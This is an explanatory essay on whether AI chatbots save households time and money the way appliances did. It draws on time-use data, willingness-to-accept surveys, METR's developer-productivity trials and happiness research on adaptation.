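δ is the gain in efficiency on productive tasks. If η is below 1, people spend less time on a task when it gets easier. Since e^1.014 is 2.76, the economists report a gain of 176%. If ChatGPT also made leisure browsing somewhat better, a smaller gain on productive tasks is enough to explain the gap, and the figure falls to 76%. Iscenko and colleagues restate the range as a time saving of 43% to 64%, because a task done 1.76 times as fast takes 43% less time.

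That restatement leaves out the factor (1 − η), which is included in the published range for what the economists call "scaled" efficiency. Their preferred assumptions put η at about 0.84, so finding δ itself means dividing by 0.16. The range then runs from a speed-up of about 32 times to one of more than 500 times. Their own example of a dramatic saving is a leaking tap, where ChatGPT replaces 20 to 30 minutes of searching with less than two, a speed-up of 10 to 15 times on an unusually favourable task. An average speed-up of 32 times is therefore not credible, and the error most likely comes from the leisure estimate used in the model.

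The evidence on what people were doing is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a model. In the half-hour around each use of ChatGPT, 80% of browsing was on productive sites, about 25 percentage points more than among similar people who never used it. People who adopted ChatGPT also spent a smaller share of their time on search engines and a larger share on games. ChatGPT probably sped up some searching, but the records don't show how much, or whether anyone had more free time as a result. They also end in 2024, before agents that can fill in a form or place an order were common.

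Blank finds the result in Stanford's *AI's big productivity boost?* hopeful because AI helps people get through tedious tasks, but less hopeful because they don't seem to spend the spare time learning new skills. Judged by felt benefit, though, spending that time on games may be worth as much to people as taking a class.

### Cognitive household labour

Browsing records and time diaries don't capture the work people do in their heads, which Allison Daminger calls cognitive labour. She compares it to "project management for the household" in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Research about cognitive labor by Allison Daminger featured in ABC news* (2026). For example, a parent might notice that a child's shoes are getting tight, look at what is on sale, choose a pair and check that they arrive before term starts. If she remembers the shoes while washing up, her time diary shows only washing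 up. The limit of 2 hours 45 minutes leaves out much of this work.

Altman and Humberd (2023) argue that, unlike earlier household technology, AI and self-driving cars may ease the burden of anticipating, planning, deciding and overseeing, and may narrow the gap between women's and men's domestic work. For example, a car that drives a teenager to football practice would save a parent from making the trip and from arranging it.

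In Daminger's interviews with couples, men and women tend to share the research and the decisions, while women do more of the noticing and monitoring, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Is AI the Answer to Moms’ Mental Overload?*. A chatbot that waits for a question is most useful for research, so it could save a couple time and still leave the woman to do the noticing and monitoring mostly alone. Assistants such as Pulse, which prompt the user first, try to take over some of the noticing, though Axios raises the possibility that they will simply excuse male partners from doing it.

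In *Labor and love*, Daminger expects AI to change the mix of cognitive chores and remove some drudgery without making the total much smaller. She thinks dishwashers and dryers did the same for physical chores. Delegating also creates work. She could tell an assistant to keep her mornings free, but she makes exceptions for colleagues abroad, and she likes to run when the rain stops. Someone would have to explain these preferences to the assistant and keep them up to date. She thinks AI could be "the best Helper ever" but that a person will remain the manager, because running a family depends on knowing what its members need and care about.

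The argument about delegation is stronger, though better software could weaken it, since an assistant that reads the calendar and the weather forecast needs less explained to it. Her point about care is about which work people should want to give up. A parent may want to keep noticing when a child is unhappy but be glad to stop comparing car insurance. Her claims and those of Altman and Humberd are predictions, and neither side has measurements of mental load before and after a family starts using AI.

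### A time-saving or a time-using good?

Economic historians divide household goods into time-saving ones, which shorten chores, and time-using ones, which fill leisure. *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (Bowden and Offer, 1994) explains that entertainment goods spread faster than housework appliances in Britain and the United States because the whole family could enjoy a television, while housework appliances were associated with women. It also argues that appliances did not shorten domestic working hours until television gave people something else to do with the time.

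Chatbots have spread as fast as an entertainment good, but because they are free to try, speed alone doesn't show whether they are one. The evidence on how people use them is mixed. In Google's worldwide data, leisure was the largest category, with 26.4% of conversations, followed by education with 20.7% and household activities with 11%. Blank and colleagues found mostly productive tasks, but the two studies measured use differently. Google classified the conversations themselves, including those on phones, and a question about which film to watch counts as leisure even if it saves ten minutes of scrolling. Blank and colleagues inferred the purpose from other websites open around the same time on a home computer.

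The time people spend with a chatbot is better evidence of whether it is a time-saving or a time-using good. Americans watched television for about 18 hours a week in 2025. ChatGPT's 0.4% of home browsing in late 2024 is tiny by comparison, though including phone use would raise it. This suggests that ChatGPT was mainly a time-saving good, and its users seem to have spent more time on older time-using goods such as games. That would fit Bowden and Offer's account of television, in which entertainment absorbed time once spent on chores. Chatbots could become time-using goods if people start spending their evenings talking to them for company.

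### Household robots

Automating the 18.8 hours of mostly physical work would require robots. Iscenko and colleagues cite a 2023 forecast by Hertog and colleagues that automation could save 50% to 60% of the time spent on unpaid domestic work. Since the tasks a chatbot can help with make up less than a quarter of the total, most of that saving would have to come from machines that can handle dishes and laundry.

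The best-known candidate is NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* reported in August 2026 that the company planned to reach its first private American customers by the end of the year, charging at least $20,000 to buy the robot or about $500 a month to rent it. If such a robot did all the cooking, washing up, laundry and cleaning that two average adults do, the rent would come to about $6.50 per hour of housework saved, which many families would gladly pay.

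Humanoid robots can't yet reliably do household chores on their own. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, wrote that he had never seen a humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish. For laundry, that would mean emptying the pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting everything away. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, July 2026) described a robot whose hands had a sense of touch and could control their grip, but said it still lacked the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that 1X's NEO was on sale, but that a human operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it.

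A robot with a remote operator may save its owner time, but somebody else is paid to do the housework, so using one is closer to hiring a maid than to buying a washing machine. Most robots that work on their own in ordinary homes are vacuum cleaners and mops, and Americans still spent an average of 2.3 hours a week cleaning indoors in 2025.

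## The money value people put on AI and on appliances

Measures of time saved miss much of what people get from a machine. A chatbot may explain a hospital letter that its user would otherwise have set aside, and a refrigerator keeps milk fresh even when it saves no time. Money values can include such benefits because each person decides what to count. Economists have asked people how much money they would accept to go without AI. They have also asked about refrigerators and washing machines, but seldom in the same way.

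### One offer per person

For the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's estimate of generative AI's value, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and three other economists asked each AI user whether they would go without AI tools for a month in exchange for a single sum, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The March 2026 survey produced 1,908 usable yes-or-no answers, roughly 270 for each sum.

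One answer reveals little about one person. But because the offers are random, the share of people who accept each sum shows how values vary among users. The economists fitted a smooth curve to these shares, in which the probability of accepting an offer of p dollars is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here α sets people's overall willingness to give up AI, and β sets how strongly they respond to more money. The median WTA, the offer that half of users would accept, is e^(−α/β). The mean is the area from $0 to $500 under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each offer. For example, if 29% of users would refuse $100, the hundredth dollar adds 29 cents to the mean.

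| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA for one month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18–64 | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| National total for a year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The total for March 2026 is $124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months, or $172.3 billion. The user count, and therefore the total, excludes people over 64.

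By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, but only because more people used AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the value per user had fallen slightly since March. If 61.8% of working-age adults used AI in July, the same share the national adoption survey found for the second quarter, the average value per user was about $120.

Users pay very little of this value to AI companies. Worldwide consumer spending on the main AI tools was about $14.2 billion in 2025, less than a tenth of the American total for March 2026. The economists compare this with William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technologies in the late twentieth century.

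### The average user and the typical user

The mean for March 2026 is almost eleven times the median. A curve with an α of about −1 and a β of about 0.41 reproduces both published figures and explains the gap.

| Offer for one month without AI | Users who would refuse, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

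As the payment offered rises, refusals fall quickly at first and then very slowly. About half of users would stop for a month for the price of a sandwich, while a large minority would turn down several hundred dollars. On this curve, the 29% who want more than $100 account for about $115 of the $124.50 average.

The median is therefore the better guide to a typical user. If all 115 million users valued AI at $11.48 a month, the national total would be about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. The larger figure is still a legitimate estimate of the total, because a technology can be worth a lot to a country when a minority of users value it very highly. But most users gain much less than the average of more than $100 a month, and having little at stake personally may affect how much AI risk they will accept.

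Data from an earlier survey support the same point without a fitted curve. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, reports the share of users who would refuse various payments to give up every chatbot for a month. Only 55.9% refused $1, so 44% would have accepted it. The share refusing was 28.4% at $55, almost the same at $150 (27.5%), and 12.2% at $400.

How often people use AI is the best predictor of how much money they would accept to give it up. In the March 2026 survey, the median for regular users was $36.90 higher than for infrequent users, after the economists allowed for other differences. The median was $9.10 higher for people who used AI at work, and $9.40 higher for men than for women. People who used AI for technical help or to look things up valued it more, but using it for writing made no significant difference. The number of AI products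 a person used also made no significant difference, perhaps because one chatbot is a good substitute for another.

Income was only weakly related to the answers, and the relationship was no longer significant once the economists controlled for how people used AI.

### How much the value has grown

The reported rise in the mean, from $98 to $124.50, is probably too large. Collis's breakdown by price comes from a survey with a mean of $98 and a top offer of $400. Joining his seven points with straight lines gives an area underneath of $98 and puts the point where half refuse between $3 and $4. The Stanford economists report the same figures for July 2025, so the data appear to be the same, although Collis dates his survey to the end of 2024.

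If so, the earlier average ignores any value above $400, while the later one counts values up to $500. Ending the March 2026 curve at $400 as well would reduce its mean to about $106. The value per user would then have risen by about 9%, not 27%, and the national total by roughly a quarter, not almost half. (The number of users grew by 17%, on the economists' own figures, and not by the 21% they state.)

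The uncertain date also affects an older total. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the American consumer surplus from generative AI at $97 billion in 2024. Collis calculated this by multiplying 82.3 million users by the same $98. We therefore can't tell whether people came to value AI more by comparing $97 billion for 2024 with $116 billion for 2025, because only the number of users changed.

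The median is clearer evidence of growth because changing the top offer hardly affects it. It was $0.52 in a small survey of 502 people in December 2024, $3.39 in the 2025 results (or $2.27 elsewhere in the same paper) and $11.48 in March 2026. But opinion changed less than the medians suggest. The curve is so flat at low prices that if five more users in every hundred had accepted in March 2026, the median would have been about $7.

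### Do the answers mean what they seem to?

Nobody in the AI surveys had to give anything up, and answers about hypothetical money can differ from what people do with real money. The economists accept this but argue that any such bias should be present in every wave of the survey, which makes the change in value over time more reliable than the value estimated in any one wave.

Experiments on Facebook give some idea of how large the bias might be. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) ran versions in which participants had to leave Facebook for a time to get the payment. According to Collis, people demanded 3.5 times as much when the offer was real as when it was hypothetical. The hypothetical question therefore understated Facebook's value, although the usual worry is that such questions overstate it.

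The median American user wanted about $38 to give up Facebook for a month when the offer was real. If the same factor of 3.5 applied to AI, which has not been tested, the AI median of $11.48 would rise to about $40, roughly level with Facebook. People who quit Facebook lose contact with friends who stay, and may feel that loss only when the offer becomes real, whereas people who give up chatbots can go back to a search engine.

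The $500 cap is a bigger problem for the mean. The economists rightly call it conservative, because 12% of respondents refused even $500 and some of them might have wanted far more, but the result also depends heavily on the cap they chose. With β below 1, the area under the refusal curve grows without limit as the cap rises, so the uncapped average is infinite. A different cap would change the mean and the total without changing the evidence on AI's value to most users. A cap of $250 would give a mean of about $76 and a total of $105 billion, while a cap of $1,000 would give a mean of about $200 and a total of $280 billion.

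The fitted curve also implies that 18% of users would refuse $500, but only 12% did, so it probably overestimates the highest values. Refusals may also reflect pressure at work, since almost half of respondents used AI for their jobs. An employee who would fall behind without AI might refuse $500 to protect a much larger salary, even if she doesn't enjoy using it. Her answer would measure what she would lose by giving up AI while her colleagues and employer kept using it.

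### Who answered, and for how long

The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. They seem to have paid attention, since nobody claimed to use a fictitious chatbot that the economists had put in the list. But people who take online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others. The economists reply that they study only AI users and take the number of users from a separate survey. This corrects the count of users, but it doesn't correct for how heavily the respondents use AI, which is the best predictor of their answers.

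Card payments suggest that the sample does lean towards heavy users. A quarter of respondents (25.5%) said they had a paid AI subscription, including those whose employer paid. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found from the card transactions of 174 million American consumers that about 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. More than half of working-age adults used AI by then, so only about one user in twenty was paying for it with a personal card. Employers' subscriptions and shared accounts explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

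Nearly all the paying customers were on plans that cost $30 a month or less, but they may value AI at far more than that. People who don't pay may also value AI, since a subscription buys only the improvement over the free version. Still, it is odd that about one user in eight turned down $500 to go a month without AI when so few pay $20 or $30 for the better version. Someone who valued a month of chatbot use at $500 would presumably want the better version.

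Egan and colleagues also found that subscribers readily switch or leave. Only 20% to 45% stayed with a major provider for a year, a smaller share than for many other subscriptions. People cared much more about having some AI service than about which one. This supports the economists' decision to ask about all AI tools together, because a person who loses one chatbot can use another. It also suggests that competition will hold prices down and leave users with much of the benefit.

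A year without AI may not cost people twelve times as much as a month. The Stanford economists think it might cost more, which would make their annual total too low. People can put off a difficult task for a month until they have the chatbot back, but they can't put off a year's work. On the other hand, a year gives them time to find alternatives.

In later Facebook experiments, about 400 people across several countries accepted payment to leave the site for a while. Two years later, 92.7% of them were active users, compared with 92.9% of other people (Brynjolfsson 2025, *GDP-B*). The break evidently did not persuade many of them that they could live without Facebook. A break from AI might not persuade people either, though they might learn to manage without it during a longer one.

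The surveys also leave out harms, and the economists mention addiction and the loss of expertise as possible ones. A habit can make a person demand more money to stop without making their life better. Brynjolfsson cites research by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that attributes 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control. If some AI use has the same cause, part of the $172 billion reflects use that people would prefer to cut. The surveys don't count harm to people who don't use AI, the profits of AI companies, or any benefits that respondents overlooked from AI built into other services. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), Collis said the method measures economic well-being, meaning consumer surplus, not well-being more broadly.

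### What appliances are worth

The fullest set of money values for appliances comes from *Beyond GDP*, a 2021 study by the economist Tim Kane of the Hoover Institution. Kane first held a contest in which more than 1,000 Americans guessed how the typical person would answer questions about giving things up. He found that people gave fewer zeros and fewer enormous figures when guessing for others than when answering for themselves. He then invited the best guessers to value 101 items, and 51 agreed. They estimated the least cash the average person would accept to go without each item for a year.

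The same people also put a money value on an extra hour of free time each day. The median was $6,570 a year, or $18 an hour, so the other values can be restated as hours of free time.

| Item | Median for a year without it | Free time of equal value, hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at home | $50,000 | 53.4 |
| Running water | $50,000 | 53.4 |
| Internet | $25,000 | 26.7 |
| Television | $12,000 | 12.8 |
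| Refrigerator | $10,000 | 10.7 |
| Washing machine | $5,000 | 5.3 |
| Clothes dryer | $4,000 | 4.3 |
| Microwave | $2,500 | 2.7 |
| Vacuum cleaner | $1,990 | 2.1 |

The washing machine's 5.3 hours a week is believable. Washing by hand took Mrs Verett more than three hours longer per load than using the electric machine, and many families run several loads a week. The refrigerator's value is twice as high, though it doesn't take over a chore as a washing machine does. It stops food from spoiling, and a household without one would have to shop and cook differently every day.

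Ha-Joon Chang said he would certainly give up the internet before the washing machine. Kane's respondents thought the average American would want five times as much money to give up the internet as to give up the washing machine. But Chang had used the washing machine as shorthand for piped water, electricity and irons. Kane's respondents valued water and electricity each at twice as much as the internet, so they agreed with him if those are included.

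Spread evenly over 12 months, the value people put on the washing machine is about $417 a month, compared with $833 for the refrigerator and $166 for the vacuum cleaner. All three are far above the $11.48 median for AI, and also above the mean. At $18 an hour, the AI median is equivalent to 38 minutes of free time a month, and the mean to almost seven hours.

But the comparison is very rough. AI users said yes or no to a single offer for themselves and considered one month, while Kane's 51 respondents named any sum they liked on behalf of somebody else and considered a year. A month without a washing machine might be much less than a twelfth as bad for a family as a year without one, because the family could borrow a neighbour's or put off washing the sheets.

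Some of Kane's other results also suggest that his figures are too imprecise for fine comparisons. The median for a toothbrush was $5,000, the same as for a washing machine, and the median for shoes was $30,000, three times as much as for a refrigerator. Respondents who had grown up in poorer homes gave values more than twice the norm, perhaps because some of them remembered doing without. With so few respondents, a handful of different answers could change the order of the list.

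### The refrigerator and ChatGPT in one survey

A larger Stanford project allows a fairer comparison because it tested appliances and chatbots in the same kind of experiment. *GDP-B* (Nguyen, 2025) describes a survey of about 33,000 Americans in December 2024 and March 2025. The survey used single yes-or-no offers for digital products and for 264 ordinary items, which covered most consumer spending apart from housing. All respondents used a refrigerator, and half used ChatGPT.

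Brynjolfsson's summary of the early results lists the refrigerator among the items with the highest medians, along with electricity, running water, cars, health insurance, smartphones and the toothbrush, which Kane's respondents also prized. ChatGPT had a median of $25 a month, which Brynjolfsson compares to eating bananas or going to the museum. It was among the 203 items with medians between $1 and $100, while 47 items had medians above $100.

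Brynjolfsson called these findings "very preliminary", and the $25 figure for ChatGPT is hard to reconcile with the other surveys. In the 2025 results, users wanted only $3.39 to give up all AI tools, though they should want more for giving up every chatbot than for giving up ChatGPT alone. The ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amount. Americans in early 2025 valued their refrigerators more than ChatGPT, whether the right figure for ChatGPT was $3 or $25.

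In a study of 13 countries, Collis and his colleagues estimated that ten established digital services, including Google Search, YouTube, WhatsApp and Amazon, were worth $1.29 trillion a year to American users. The $172 billion for generative AI is about 13% of that. The gap may be smaller than this percentage implies, because the older services had been available for much longer and the researchers based their estimates on real payments to people who gave up Facebook.

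### Why the values cannot simply be added or ranked

Each of these answers depends on what else people are allowed to keep. Kane told his respondents to imagine losing only one item. A family without a washing machine can still go to a laundrette, but a family without electricity also loses the use of its washing machine, refrigerator, vacuum cleaner and chatbot. Kane calls such values nested. When he asked about the whole country losing electricity, so that nobody could charge a phone at work or use a neighbour's oven, the median rose from $50,000 to $1 million.

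Adding the items up would therefore count the same benefits many times. Nguyen suggests that the total surplus from ordinary goods could be anywhere between "infinity and almost zero", depending on the alternatives. Losing the ability to buy anything would be ruinous, but losing one apple makes no difference when another is beside it. His project deals with this by grouping close substitutes, such as Google Maps and Apple Maps. Grouped this way, 24 categories of digital goods were worth about $900 a month, but the sum still doesn't account for substitution between categories.

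The median for AI is low partly because the alternatives are good. Under the Stanford question, people would lose every chatbot but keep search engines, colleagues, textbooks and their own ability to write an email. Someone who lost a washing machine would still have the laundrette and the sink, but the sink is a much worse substitute for the machine than a search engine is for most of what people ask chatbots. If schools, offices and shops come to assume that everyone has an AI assistant, the alternatives to AI will get worse and people will demand more money to give it up, even if the assistant itself is no better.

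Something similar happened with appliances, but no survey recorded the change. No study in 1925 offered housewives a random sum to give up their new washing machines for a month. Kane's respondents valued the machine only after habits had adapted to it. The fairest comparison for AI in 2026 would be with the washing machine about four years after it first went on sale, but there is no figure for that period.

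## Why felt benefits and promised benefits differ

When household appliances were new, magazines and shops made large promises about them. In 1920 the Ladies' Home Journal told readers that appliances could save a family of four 18.5 hours of housework a week. Adamopoulou and colleagues report that 8.5 of those hours would come from preparing meals, and 7.75 from cleaning, washing up, laundry and ironing.

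The promise was reasonable for a fixed amount of work. Mrs Verett, for example, saved six hours on one load of laundry. But readers would naturally have expected 18.5 spare hours, and Ramey estimates that full-time housewives worked about as long at home in 1965 as in the 1920s. Even their time in the kitchen fell by only three to seven hours.

Later advertisements promised leisure outright. In the 1930s an appliance shop in Dublin told the "Mistress of the Home" that she would be "free to rest and read". In 1929 Christine Frederick, an American expert on household efficiency, advised sellers to always ask whether a device gave the housewife more leisure.

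The leaders of AI companies have promised abundance more often than free time. Stevenson quotes some of them in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*. In 2023 Elon Musk predicted "no scarcity" and a world where "everyone can have whatever goods and services they want". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of "a country of geniuses in a data center", and in 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of "radical abundance".

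These phrases describe artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people at intellectual work in general, so the modest savings from today's chatbots don't refute them. They also have no date or quantity attached, which makes them much harder to check than a figure like 18.5 hours a week. But people can judge AI only by the tools they have, and half of American users would give those up for a month in exchange for about $11.

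Felt and promised benefits may differ for several reasons. People may misjudge how much time they save, or get used to the gain and stop noticing it. The gain may go to someone else, or new tasks may take up the time saved. The gain may also come late or only once, or be real but seem small compared with what was promised.

### Misjudging the time saved

The clearest evidence of misjudgment comes from METR's trial of software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed tasks their projects needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether they could use AI for each task. They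 completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools of early 2025.

The table restates the results for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
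| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers finished the study believing that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when the work had actually taken them almost that much longer. They had predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so they had nothing to check their belief against.

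Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort. Easier work may feel shorter, in which case their mistake about time came from a real felt benefit. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers had traded speed for ease and found the evidence unclear.

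The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, which early-2025 AI handled poorly. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to other settings or later models. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the models had become much more capable since he took part in February.

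METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, points towards a speed-up. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though the uncertainty range for each estimate includes zero. The true effect is probably larger, because some people who expected the most from AI refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

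Some developers therefore turned down $50 an hour rather than work without AI. METR thinks the pay cut from $150 also put people off, but these refusals are still stronger evidence of felt benefit than answers to a hypothetical question.

This kind of misjudgment makes AI seem more useful than it is, so it may explain why users report larger gains than researchers measure. It can't explain why people feel less benefit than company leaders promise. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents thought AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025. That was in the middle of the period when Becker and colleagues were measuring a slowdown, though among different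 people.

METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects these staff had the earlier trial in mind, which may have made their answers more accurate or just more cautious.

### Getting used to the gain

Around 1910, Christine Frederick spent almost an hour a day cleaning and filling seven oil lamps at her house on Long Island. Electric light made that chore unnecessary, but hardly anyone who has it now thinks of it as saving them an hour a day.

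Easterlin (2001), in *Income and Happiness*, turned this kind of adaptation into a theory of why people expect gains in happiness that never come. At any one time, richer people are happier on average than poorer people. But as people's incomes rise over their lives, so do their material aspirations, and their happiness stays about the same. A simple version of the idea is

H = ln(y/A)

where H is happiness, y is income and A is the income a person thinks she needs. If she imagines her income doubling while her needs stay the same, she expects H to rise by ln 2, or about 0.69. If A has also doubled by the time she gets the money, H hasn't changed.

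Easterlin supported the theory with a survey that the psychologist Hadley Cantril conducted in 14 countries. Cantril asked people to rate their lives on a ladder from zero to ten, as they were now, as they had been five years ago and as they expected them to be in five years. On average, adults under 30 placed their present lives one rung above their lives five years earlier, and expected to climb another 2.2 rungs in the next five. Americans gave similar answers in 36 surveys between 1959 and 1985. In every survey they expected, on average, to be happier in future, but their average happiness did not rise over the whole period.

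The same thing seems to have happened with appliances in Japan. In the late 1950s, a Japanese family's three status symbols were a black-and-white television, a refrigerator and a washing machine, according to The Japan Times' *If affluence fails to please* (2006). By the late 1960s they were a colour television, a car and an air conditioner. The washing machine was just as useful as before, but it no longer marked a family as doing well.

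Easterlin found that reported happiness in Japan stayed flat while these goods spread. The data, recorded in the World Database of Happiness under *Study Easterlin (2005c)*, come from interviews with about 60,000 adults between 1958 and 1987. Average life satisfaction had no statistically significant link with GDP per person. In *Will Raising the Incomes of All Increase the Happiness of All*, Easterlin argued that the standards by which people judge their material lives rise in proportion to a society's income.

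Other economists dispute this. Bates (2008), in *Is anything left of the Easterlin paradox?*, distinguishes the claim that people in rich countries are no happier than people in poor ones from the claim that countries don't become happier as they grow richer. He considers the first plainly wrong. Japan was important evidence for the second, but Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that the flat trend in satisfaction there came from changes in the survey's wording. In periods when the wording stayed the same, satisfaction rose with income.

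The objection is serious, because changing the answer options can hide a real improvement. But life satisfaction in Japan didn't always move with economic growth later either. It stagnated in the 1980s, when the economy was growing strongly, and rose between 1990 and 2010, when growth was modest.

Even if Stevenson and Wolfers are right, happiness surveys would probably miss most of what appliances or AI have added so far. Stevenson reports that well-being W rises with the logarithm of income, which we can write as

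W = a + b ln y

Doubling a family's income raises W by 0.69b, while a 1% rise adds 0.01b, about a seventieth as much. If half of AI users would give up AI for a year for $138 (12 times the monthly median), then for most of them it is worth well under 1% of income. A gain that small could be real without showing up in a national survey.

American women's happiness is harder to explain this way. Their housework fell fastest between 1965 and 1975, yet Stevenson reports that their well-being declined during the 1970s and 1980s. Their roles at work and in the family were also changing quickly, so the decline doesn't show that doing less housework made them unhappy. But it suggests that any benefit they felt from doing less was too small to outweigh everything else.

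*Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* (Whillans and West, 2022) tested the effect of spare time more directly. It studied working mothers in Kibera, an informal settlement in Nairobi, who did about 40 hours of paid work and 41 hours of unpaid work a week. For three weeks, one group received vouchers for prepared meals or laundry, which an earlier pilot suggested would save three to seven hours a week. A second group received the cost of the vouchers in cash, 500 Kenyan shillings (about $5) a week. A control group received neither. All three groups were paid for completing surveys.

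The vouchers clearly lightened the women's workload. On a scale from −3 to 3, where negative numbers mean a lighter burden of unpaid work, the voucher group averaged −2.27 and the cash group −0.67. But well-being, stress and conflict at home improved by similar amounts in the voucher, cash and control groups.

Three weeks is too short to say much about long-term adaptation, and the control group's well-being may have improved too, because payments for the surveys raised its members' incomes by 14%. In an earlier experiment in Vancouver, 60 working adults were in a better mood after spending $40 on something that saved time than after buying themselves a material good. These adults were much wealthier than the women in Kibera, and the experiment measured their mood only at the time. The Kenyan result is still relevant because the women noticed that they had less to do, but this made no detectable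 difference to how they felt about their lives overall.

### New tasks and other people's gains

When a task becomes easier, people also tend to do more of it, as they did with laundry. METR (2026) shows how this can inflate estimates of AI's benefit. Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests (proposed code changes), and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time needed for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents.

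If she still divides her day equally, she now produces four documents and eight pull requests. Without AI this would have taken 12 hours, so she can truthfully say she does it 50% faster. But her old day's work, four of each, would now take six hours, so she does that work 33% faster. The gain in value lies between the two. If the value of her day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by 41%.

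The measures differ much more when AI has a larger effect, as in METR's other example, where a pull request that used to take five hours now takes one.

| Gain from AI | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old mix of tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value of the day's work | 41% | 124% |
| Speed on the new mix of tasks | 50% | 200% |

In the second case, an engineer who estimates how long her current work would have taken without AI will report a 200% gain, although the value of her work has risen by only 124%. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value job that someone does only because AI has made it quick. Building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset might be one.

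However, an engineer who chooses her own tasks still gains from switching. In both examples, the value of her day rises by more than the speed-up on her old work. She is less likely to benefit if a manager chooses the extra tasks, or if she works the longer days that American diaries suggest.

A worker can save time by using AI to write a report, but if the report is bad, the colleague who receives it has to spend time fixing it. The technology newsletter Platformer describes "workslop", AI-generated material that looks like good work but doesn't move a task forward. It cites a CNBC report that about 40% of workslop comes from colleagues at the same level and at least 16% from people higher up.

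Who gets the money also matters. Under the logarithmic formula, an extra $10,000 raises the well-being of someone who earns $20,000 about eight times as much as that of someone who earns $200,000. Stevenson thinks the concentration of income gains at the top may partly explain why Americans' happiness has declined since the early 1990s, although they also spend less time with friends and report more loneliness. If most of the profit from AI goes to people who are already rich, national income could rise a great deal while the typical person feels little benefit.

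Unequal profits explain the gap between promised and felt benefits better at work than at home. Consumers keep most of the value of the chatbots they use in their own time because they pay AI companies so little for them. If those benefits also feel small, unequal profits can't be the main reason.

### Gains that come late or only once

New technology has been slow to benefit ordinary people before. Between 1760 and 1840, a period historians call the Engels pause, output per person in Britain rose while real wages hardly grew. Crowding, coal smoke and poor sanitation made industrial cities deadly, and life expectancy in England and Wales broadly stagnated until the 1870s. Stevenson points out that a typical person born when the new machines were taking off would have finished working before the machines benefited ordinary people. She thinks the early years of advanced AI could be similar,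 with a few firms taking much of the value before wages rise.

American housework followed a milder version of this pattern. Housewives' hours fell sharply only after 1965, and household appliances may not have caused the drop.

This explanation can excuse any disappointment, because someone who expects abundance from AI can always say that it hasn't arrived yet. The claim can't be tested without a date. METR's respondents gave one when they forecast that by March 2027 AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable as it would be without AI. AI also improves much faster than steam engines did. Among developers who took part in both of METR's trials, the estimated effect of AI went from a slowdown to a speed-up in about a year.

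Other gains come quickly but only once, as Robert Gordon argued. When electric light saved Frederick the hour she spent on oil lamps, her generation could feel the difference, but people born later could not because they had never done the chore.

AI may escape this limit for a while, because each new model can do tasks the last one couldn't. It is unclear whether people feel a series of small improvements as strongly as one large one.

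### The promise as a yardstick

A family that expected 18.5 free hours and got six might be disappointed, while neighbours who expected none would be delighted with six. Easterlin's theory implies something similar, since people judge their lives against standards that change. If AI's makers promise an end to scarcity, a good tool that saves two hours a week may look like a failure.

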